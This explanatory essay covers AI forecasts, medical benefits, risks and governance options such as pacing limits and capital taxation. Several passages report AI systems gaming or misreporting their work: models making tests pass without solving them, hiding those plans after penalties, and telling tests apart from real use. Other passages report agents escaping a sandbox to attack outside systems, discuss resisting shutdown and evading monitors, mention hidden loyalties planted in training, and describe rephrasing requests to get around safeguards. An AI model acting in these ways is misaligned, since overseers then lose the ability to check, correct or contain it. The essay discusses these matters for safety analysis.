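Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September, and four had failed. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary, Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger covers the most publicized predictions, so its 20% success rate does not describe forecasters in general.

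Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 also failed, but it had come true by September 2026 at Anthropic, the company he leads. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that what AI company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months.

Older forecasts often went wrong on a single input. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of models by Cotra and Davidson that predicted AI progress from compute. The models were close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but they assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a fourfold and a 240-fold improvement.

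Since 2024, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and in mathematics, while several of the best-known predictions that proved too early were about AI replacing people at work. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds something similar in a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions, such as chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, mostly came true, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

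That pattern is a reason to take early dates for AI's abilities seriously and to give much wider ranges for when those abilities will change most people's work, but it doesn't justify moving every forecast earlier. Todd's early mistakes came partly from doubting that the faster trend would last, and forecasters who now assume it will keep accelerating could make the opposite mistake. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but the evidence doesn't support near-certainty about 2027 or 2040.

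## What could people gain, and what could go wrong?

If AI comes to surpass people at research, some of the largest gains could be in medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, "powerful AI" would make the progress in biology that would otherwise take 50 to 100 years. He uses the term to mean millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

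The prediction rests on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei concludes that biology is short of insight, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on hindsight, because nobody counts the ideas that looked just as promising and failed.

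Some of Amodei's forecasts go further than a compressed century of progress would. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, and a century at that rate would cut them by 87%. The 95% reduction that Amodei considers possible would take almost 150 years. Amodei also suggests that lifespans could double to 150, since life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But that increase came largely from preventing early deaths, which is a different problem from slowing ageing.

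### One drug, from idea to patient

The table gives rough times for developing a new drug. The "with AI" column assumes that AI does all the thinking very quickly, while experiments and trials take nearly as long as they do now.

| Step | Now | With AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a protein to target | 1 year | 3 months | Experiments on cells |
| Design and refine a molecule | 3 years | 9 months | Making and testing candidates |
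| Test it in animals and make the first batches | 18 months | 15 months | Watching for harm, setting up production |
| Test it in people | 6 years | 5.5 years | Recruiting and following patients |
| Get approval | 1 year | 1 year | The regulator's review |
| Total | 12.5 years | 8.75 years | |

The best recent evidence is about the design step. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which GPT-6.2 designed very small proteins to attach to five human proteins. A partner laboratory made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. Eighteen of these bound to IL-17A, an immune protein involved in the skin disease psoriasis,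 and only one bound to TrkA.

One specialised model still chose the amino acids that would fold into each shape, and two others filtered the candidates before the laboratory made them. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, the specialised design program RFdiffusion had a 19% success rate in its original paper. That comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of targets. Specialised programs are also improving, and UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced a new one in October.

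A 10.9% success rate is already useful. If each design has that chance, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. So AI can probably shorten this step, but binding is only the start. Faisal notes that OpenAI published no data on how strongly the proteins bind, whether they have a useful effect or whether they are toxic. Chemists also have to decide which compounds to test next, a skill that OpenAI began measuring with a separate benchmark in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*

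Trials take the most time, and Amodei argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Small improvements do take more patients to detect. Suppose 30% of patients recover on the existing treatment. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a new drug that raises recovery to 35%, a trial needs about 1,370 patients in each group. If the drug raises recovery to 70%, 21 patients in each group are enough. Safety testing still requires large numbers. Researchers must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that harms one patient in 1,000.

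Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators cleared in about nine months, as an example of fast trials. The vaccines moved quickly partly because they worked very well, but the pandemic also helped. So many people were catching the virus that researchers could compare infection rates within months, and governments paid for factories before the trial results were in. A drug for Alzheimer's disease would have neither advantage.

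The length of this process matters for the compressed century because scientists usually learn from one treatment before designing the next. Amodei expects a drug to take about a year from start to finish, which would allow five to ten rounds in the period. If each drug took almost nine years, there would be time for only one round. AI could run many projects side by side, but that would not shorten the wait between rounds. Better simulations or cell tests could replace some trials, and Amodei hopes AI will develop them. Until it does, a tenfold speed-up is much more plausible for discoveries than for cures.

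One commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum thread, thinks Amodei's forecast is too cautious because it assumes AI will stay only slightly above the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei expects AI to improve AI, but predicts that extra intelligence will bring smaller and smaller benefits. That seems right in drug development, since even a much smarter AI would have to wait for patients to respond.

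### Cheaper goods, expertise and free time

Cheap machine labour would make goods cheaper to produce, unless land and energy became much more expensive. Customers would benefit only if sellers competed, since a monopolist could keep charging the old price.

Expertise could get much cheaper than goods, because an answer from an AI needs little besides compute. Someone in a village without doctors could get a specialist's opinion from an AI by phone. She would still need medicine and perhaps a surgeon, and the opinion would have to be right. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews evidence from before December 2025, found that AI was not yet reliable enough for many high-stakes uses. AI use was also below 10% in many poorer countries. Relying on AI may weaken human expertise. In one study the review describes, clinicians who had used AI for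 several months to help find tumours were about 6% worse at finding them without it.

To be free from necessary work, people would need income from something other than wages, such as shares or public payments, and they would have to want more free time. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people would be four to eight times richer and would work 15 hours a week. He was about right on income, but people still work far more than 15 hours, partly because they chose to buy more things.

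Besides income, work provides structure, identity, social connection, status and bargaining power, according to Ruan (2026) in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. People who get money without working for it don't seem to become miserable, though. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2020) found that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But most winners keep working, so the study can't show how people would feel if nobody needed them to work.

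### If states and firms no longer need people

Bargaining power may be the hardest of these to replace. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, companies and culture serve people partly because they depend on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers. If AI did the work, leaders would have less reason to do what the public wants. This could happen even if no AI misbehaved and no one seized power. Companies that let AI make their decisions might outcompete those that waited for human managers, until people no longer made most of the important decisions.

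*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI to oil. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on ordinary people's work. If a tenth of them go on strike, it loses 8% of its revenue. If it instead gets 5% from those taxes and the rest from AI companies, the same strike reduces its revenue by only 0.5%, and it has less reason to listen to the strikers or to pay for their children's schools.

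The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no sign that oil made them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect people, but even an oil state needs human police, officials and soldiers, a need that full automation would remove.

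Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians in democracies compete for their support because they vote. Votes could protect everyone else in the same way. The comparison is less reassuring if nobody's labour is needed, because pensioners today live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and human officials count the votes and carry out the result.

People may also hand over decisions without meaning to. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. This makes a slow loss of human influence plausible, though correcting labels is very different from running a country.

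### Control by a few people

A small group could also use AI to take power deliberately. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but the attempt collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI that could replace soldiers, officials and programmers would refuse such orders only if its developers had designed it to.

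In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could replace officials with AI that obeys only him. A company's leaders could keep their best models for themselves and use them to plan strategy or break into computers. Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, which might stay hidden while governments and armies adopted the model.

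No one has yet used AI to take power, so the concern that someone could rests on reasoning and on the small number of organisations able to try. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But several companies have models of similar ability, prices are falling quickly, and armies still consist mostly of people, all of which weaken the concern.

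Competition protects the public only if leads stay small, and a feedback loop could turn an ordinary commercial lead into a strategic one. In the earlier model of an intelligence explosion with *r* at 2, the first doubling of software quality takes six months, so a company with a three-month lead has software about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. By the fifth doubling, which takes 1.5 months, the same lead makes its software at least four times as good.

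### AI that its overseers can't control

Whoever owns a powerful AI might be unable to control it. Training rewards whatever a grader scores highly, which may differ from what the developers want. A model might learn to get high scores in ways they wouldn't approve of, or acquire a goal they didn't intend. Such a goal could be hard to notice, especially once the model's work became too difficult for people to check. The model might resist correction, because being shut down or retrained would prevent it from achieving most goals. If it also had access to money, computers and people who trusted it, its developers might have no clear way to regain control.

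An OpenAI experiment shows how the early steps could happen. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, so a second model reading that reasoning could catch it. The researchers then penalised the model in training for writing such plans. With enough of this training, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

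Safety tests can miss problems. Bengio and colleagues report that models have increasingly learned to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Monitoring helps, but the scale of AI use makes it difficult. If a million copies of a model each take 100 important actions a day and one action in a million is harmful, there are 100 harmful actions a day. A monitor that catches 99% of them misses one a day. It would miss more if the model were trying to avoid detection, because the model would act where the monitor was weakest.

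Bengio and colleagues also provide the best reason for doubt, concluding that the systems they reviewed lacked the abilities needed to escape control. Many worrying results come from artificial situations, and cheating on a programming test is very different from pursuing a secret goal for months. The review found too little evidence to determine whether such behaviour would grow into a loss of control as AI improved. But its conclusion about ability is already old. At METR's latest growth rate, the length of tasks AI can complete has increased about tenfold in the past year. Confidence that AI can't escape control should therefore depend on tests of current models, but those tests are becoming harder to trust.

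### Dangerous skills for more people

Very few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and most of them don't know how. Suppose 800 people in the world would release a dangerous pathogen if they could, and one person in 100,000 has the necessary skill. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.008. If AI gives one person in 100 the skill, the expected number rises to eight, even if the number of people with the intent stays at 800.

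AI has some dangerous abilities. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, an OpenAI model from June 2026, tested with its biological safety filters off, beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four benchmarks of biological knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the GPT-6 Astra model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. It scored 100% on one test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 42.4% on another such test.

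A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, and knowledge may not be the main obstacle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its release of anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 is not known to have killed anyone. Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to assess how much these practical barriers still limit people who have help from AI. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons.

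Defenders can use the same abilities, especially in cybersecurity, where a company can use AI to find a flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Defence looks harder in biology, because vaccinating a billion people takes months, while a software company can send a fix to a billion computers in a day. Safeguards on AI models help, but users can sometimes get around them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its parameters for download.

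### Why speed is dangerous in itself

People have usually had time to adapt to dangerous inventions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, which would force governments to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. They expect new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies, races to claim resources in space, and questions about whether digital beings deserve moral consideration.

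The argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does not depend on an intelligence explosion. The paper estimates that, once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, a century of progress could take about a decade even if AI did not improve its own software, companies stopped adding compute, and algorithms improved more slowly. Fields with slow steps, such as clinical trials in drug development, might not move that fast, but some of the most dangerous technologies, such as cyberweapons, don't need clinical trials.

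The history of nuclear weapons shows how diplomacy could fall behind technology. Governments took 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If technology had advanced ten times as fast while diplomacy took just as long, the treaty would have come after 230 years' worth of technical progress and might have dealt with the wrong weapons.

Governments that act early on AI may choose bad rules, while those that wait for good evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Faster progress makes it worse, since evidence about one generation of AI may be out of date before anyone has studied it properly.

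AI could also help people decide faster, by forecasting the effects of a policy or finding a compromise between rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse count better collective decisions among the main opportunities. But these tools will only help if they are ready before the dangers arrive and people trust them. Some decisions should still take time, because voters and legislators need to understand a proposal before they can agree to it.

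### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones modeled a simple version of this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use AI before stopping, and it keeps what it has gained.

A person's well-being each year is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*),

where *c* is consumption, equal to 1 today, and *ū* reflects the value of being alive. When *γ* is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of *c*. The key parameter is *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones sets *ū* so that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption, roughly what Americans' choices about risky jobs and safety imply.

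As people get richer, they have more to lose and value extra consumption less. They should stop when a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times a year's consumption, where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the annual risk. Here *g*/*δ* is 10.

| *γ* | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
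| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

With *γ* at 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With *γ* at 2, even infinite consumption would raise well-being only from 6 to 7, and people would accept at most a 14% one-off risk to get it. Many economists consider values around 2 more realistic than 1. Whatever *γ* is, society shouldn't use AI at all if the annual risk is above about 1.7%, because the ratio then starts below six.

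Safer AI doesn't necessarily lower the total risk. If the annual risk falls to 0.5% and *γ* is 2, society should use AI for 11 years instead of 4.5, and the total risk rises slightly, to 5.3%. People are still better off, because they gain more in return.

Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI extends their lives, since extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption. The case for taking risks with AI is therefore stronger if Amodei is right about medicine than if AI only makes people richer. But the model assumes everyone shares the benefits equally. A person whose income and health AI did not improve would face the same risk of extinction and have no reason to accept it.

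## How could the transition be managed?

In Jones's model, AI carries a fixed risk each year and everyone shares the gains equally. Companies and governments can change both, by slowing AI down or making it safer, and by deciding who receives the income it produces. Which measures would work depends partly on whether AI transforms the economy over two years or twenty.

### Why people in AI companies asked for limits

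In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The signatories stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

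Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed test environment and, without being asked to, attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now, because current models show many of the faults that researchers need to study.

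A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. If two companies would both rather go slowly together than race, but each gains by going fast whatever the other does, both will go fast. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An enforceable agreement would solve the problem, but competitors who agree to hold back products may be breaking competition law. Amodei therefore says some kinds of coordination would need government support.

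### Limits on ability and on speed

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time. Companies would need safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they are not asking for a halt.

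One proposal is to limit models by setting the lowest perplexity they may reach. Perplexity is easy to measure but, as Kaplan objects, it misses much of what makes models capable. Companies would also have to agree on which safeguards are adequate, and adequacy is much harder to measure.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would limit speed as well. It would stop AI from improving itself without people involved, and require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside each company. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already applies a version of the speed limit to itself.

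Limits like these would burden companies little if progress is slow, because companies would rarely reach them. If progress is fast, governments or companies would have to agree on the limits in time for them to work.

### Four ways to slow US developers

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four rules that the US government could impose. The group proposes starting with the simplest and moving to better ones as auditors gain experience, using only one of the middle two.

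| Rule | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Use all their compute to serve customers | They could save up training data and keep making existing models cheaper to run |
| Compute minimums | Use, for example, 70% to serve customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, while AI is less dangerous and less useful for safety research |
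| Age limit | Use AI for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk cap | Stay below a monthly level of risk that outside assessors estimate | The estimates are subjective, so companies and governments could influence them |

The compute minimums would leave 5% of compute for making models more capable, and the group assumes that the safety research would contribute as much progress as another 5%. For a company that had been using half its compute on development, the resulting 10% would be a fivefold cut. Once AI does most of the research, the AI researchers and their experiments both run on this compute, so research effort would fall by about as much.

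The age limit has the largest effect when progress is fastest. If AI's research ability doubles once a year, the newest model is 1.7 times as capable as a nine-month-old one. If it doubles every two months, the newest model is 23 times as capable. People who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion could accept this rule, since by their forecast it would have little effect.

The risk cap limits danger directly, so a company could go faster by making its AI safer. The group's example allows each company a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Three companies at that limit would together reach a 40% risk in about 17 months. The group admits this is enormously high compared with aviation, where regulators allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It chose the 1% figure because it thinks racing at full speed could carry a 75% risk, and the United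 States acting alone could not get the risk much lower without falling behind China. The 1% and 75% figures are illustrations, not measurements.

The group estimates that US companies lead China's by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms. A slowdown by the United States alone would therefore help in a two-year transition but hardly at all in a twenty-year one. All the group's members favour strong limits by the time AI can fully automate coding, but they disagree about whether to impose them today.

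### Plan A, a deal between the United States and China

A longer slowdown would have to include China. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes one in detail in a scenario called Plan A, which the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, explains the steps. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5% of the chips. China could hide the rest, but the group calculates that a secret project with so few chips would take more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage.

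Companies would keep training models under a capability limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at about the level of the most brilliant people. Billions of copies of these models, under guard in secure data centres, would then spend several years working out how to make superintelligence safe.

Going too slowly would also put Plan A at risk. Arms treaties often collapse within a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would let people train dangerous AI on ever smaller machines, until inspectors could no longer find them all. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the plan has to finish within a few decades at most.

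China might agree because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. It would have less reason to agree if it caught up, and American leaders have a reason to refuse a deal that helps China. The inspection equipment would also take one or two years to develop, so in a two-year transition the deal could arrive too late unless that work starts before the transition does. One reader of *AI 2040* objected in a comment that if leaders came to believe superintelligence was near and dangerous, they might take over the AI companies themselves instead of leaving them in private hands under a treaty. The plan doesn't cover that outcome, although governments have often taken control of industries in wartime.

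### Calls for a halt

Other campaigners want companies to stop or slow the development of advanced AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a newer movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

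Supporters of a halt argue that developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it, so a moderate slowdown would only delay disaster. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He thinks companies can build AI safely and fears that authoritarian states would get it first if democracies stopped.

A halt would also become harder to enforce over time. Suppose better algorithms make training 2.5 times as efficient each year. A dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,000 in five years and about 10 in ten years. Governments could also ban research on better algorithms, but a few people with laptops are much harder for inspectors to find than a giant data centre. A halt is therefore most practical as a short emergency measure, and something else would have to replace it within a few years.

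### What a slowdown would cost

The main drawback of a slowdown is that AI's benefits would arrive later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI-designed treatments would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about six million more deaths. There are about eight billion people, so the delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.075 percentage points. This favours a slowdown even for people who think the danger is fairly small, provided that the extra year makes AI safer. If companies wasted the year, or a less careful developer took the lead, those six million people would die without AI becoming any safer.

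Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to AI, so a sudden halt could cause a financial crisis. A rule that let companies keep selling access to existing models would do much less damage than one that closed data centres. Similarly, IFP would move chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to safety work and to spreading existing AI. It criticises a recently proposed ban on data centres for blocking useful AI along with dangerous AI.

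The other common objection is that a slowdown would let China win. Whether it would depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from American work, which is uncertain. It also depends on security, because a US company gains no lead over China if its model is stolen. Amodei wants to keep restricting chip exports to China during any slowdown, which would protect the American lead but might make a deal like Plan A harder to reach. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, has disagreed with Amodei about China all year, according to Parekh.

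### Letting outsiders into AI companies

All these limits work only if someone can check whether companies obey them. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. METR's partly redacted assessment of the company shows the value and the limits of such access. An evaluator with a legal right to access would have less reason to worry about losing it.

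Companies also set thresholds in their safety policies. When a model reaches a specified dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, the company must add stronger safeguards before using or releasing it. Thresholds work at any speed of progress because they depend on a model's ability rather than a date. But each company writes its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them and can change them. OpenAI's 2025 policy, for example, allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so one company's release could lead others to weaken their safeguards, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

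In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves at all. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement among today's leaders could protect them from new competitors. These are good reasons for governments to make the rules, but they don't show that slowing down is a mistake.

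### The rules in December 2026

The United States has no general federal law on the safety of advanced AI. On September 29, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Any new law would have to pass a Congress that Democrats will control from January.

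Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. These laws mostly require companies to disclose what they do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says that he and other safety advocates long focused on measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls, and that these are no longer enough.

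The European Union's AI Act goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers of the most powerful general models to test their models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Such thresholds are easy to apply but go out of date as algorithms improve.

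China has relied on separate rules for particular uses of AI. Companies must register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. The rules give officials a lot of control over what chatbots tell the public, but they were not written to stop a company from losing control of its AI. China and the United States have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

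None of these laws limits how fast a company may improve its AI. They could support a limit later, since a government needs incident reports and trained inspectors to enforce one.

### How much capital income would replace wages?

Safe AI could still leave most people without enough to live on. Suppose an economy produces $100,000 a year per adult after replacing worn-out equipment, and pays 60% of it to workers. Wages then average $60,000 per adult and capital income $40,000. The last column of the table below shows what share of capital income people would need to receive to keep their total income at $60,000.

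| | Income per adult | Labour share | Wages per adult | Capital income per adult | Share of capital income needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $100,000 | 60% | $60,000 | $40,000 | None |
| Partial automation, some growth | $120,000 | 50% | $60,000 | $60,000 | None |
| Nearly full automation, no growth | $100,000 | 10% | $10,000 | $90,000 | 56% |
| Nearly full automation, income doubles | $200,000 | 10% | $20,000 | $180,000 | 22% |
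| Full automation, income grows fivefold | $500,000 | 0% | $0 | $500,000 | 12% |

Replacing wages gets easier as the economy grows. The dangerous time is early, if wages collapse before output rises much. In the third row, if owners also tried to reinvest half their income, the payments and investment together would exceed total capital income.

The table covers only averages. An equal payment to everyone would leave former low earners better off and former high earners worse off.

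### Cash, services or ownership

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main ways to distribute this income:

- Universal basic income pays everyone cash. Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton are among its supporters.
- Universal basic services provide things such as housing and food free of charge.
- A sovereign wealth fund owns shares on behalf of the public. Alaska's pays residents a dividend, while Norway's helps pay for public services.
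- Universal basic capital gives each person shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them.

If each option paid out the same amount, the main difference would be who controls the capital. People who receive cash can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate those companies. A state fund also votes as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. People who own shares themselves could vote as shareholders and collect dividends without relying on the state.

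That control matters if people lose the power to strike. A government could cancel a cash payment after one election, but taking away millions of people's shares would be harder. Trammell and Ho even consider replacing the strike with a switch that would let each owner shut down some machinery, though they acknowledge the immense risks. They also argue against assuming the worst, since rich countries already support pensioners and many others whose work has little market value.

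Trammell and Ho give several reasons for giving people shares instead of cash, even though people could use the cash to buy shares. People used to living on wages might save too little, and concentrated ownership could let a few owners dominate politics, which harms everyone else. A large fund can also invest and vote more cheaply than millions of small shareholders.

A government can start cash payments within months, as several did during the pandemic, but building a fund takes years. If the capital in the example economy is worth $500,000 per adult, buying 1% of it each year costs $5,000 per adult, or 5% of income. The fund would own 2% after two years, which is far too little to replace wages, and 20% after 20 years, which is almost enough for the fourth row of the table, even if it had paid out all its dividends. Waiting would probably also make the shares more expensive, because investors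 would bid up their price as full automation came closer.

Plan A includes a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The project links it to the supply of compute, which grows very quickly in the scenario. The dividend rises 64-fold in two years, while Binder estimates that even fully automated industry would grow only about fourfold in that time. A dividend is a sensible idea, but the $1.6 million figure is not a sound basis for household or national budgets.

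### What could governments tax?

About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026, *The future of tax policy*). Automation would therefore reduce the government's income just as more people needed help. The accompanying paper, *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), argues that the best replacement for labour taxes depends on how far automation has gone.

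They favour taxes on consumption while people still consume most of what the economy produces. With a 25% sales tax on everything, $125 buys goods worth $100. Someone who invests the $125 at 10% has $137.50 a year later, which buys goods worth $110. The reward for waiting is still 10%, so the tax doesn't discourage investment. A 20% tax on investment income would cut that reward to 8%. A consumption tax also reaches existing wealth, since owners pay it whenever they spend.

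The same reasoning applies to proposals for AI taxes. A charge on the text or images that a consumer buys from an AI company works like a sales tax. If the charge also applied to businesses, companies would pay it at every stage of production. A tax on robots or compute would discourage companies from buying them. Korinek and Lockwood compare such a tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Their analysis leaves out any harm that AI might do, and for someone who wants to slow AI down, discouraging investment in compute would be a benefit.

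Consumption taxes fall hardest on poorer people, who spend most of their income, unless the government returns enough of the money to them. They also raise little if owners reinvest nearly everything. If consumers spent only 20% of national income, the 25% tax would bring in 4% of it. In the extreme case, which Korinek and Lockwood call stage two, self-directed AI systems produce most output and use much of it to expand. Governments would then have to tax the machines' capital directly. In a simple model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4%. If AI systems owned $1 million of capital per person and it grew by 15% a year, a 4% tax would fund a payment of $40,000 per person in the first year. The capital would still grow by 11% a year, so the payment would double in less than seven years.

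Taxes on economic rents are useful at every stage. A rent is income beyond the minimum someone would accept to supply something, such as income from land or a monopoly. Taxing rents raises money without discouraging production, but officials find it hard to separate rents from ordinary profits. Companies could also move to countries with lower taxes, so a large tax on capital would work better if several governments adopted it together.

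### Retraining and wage insurance

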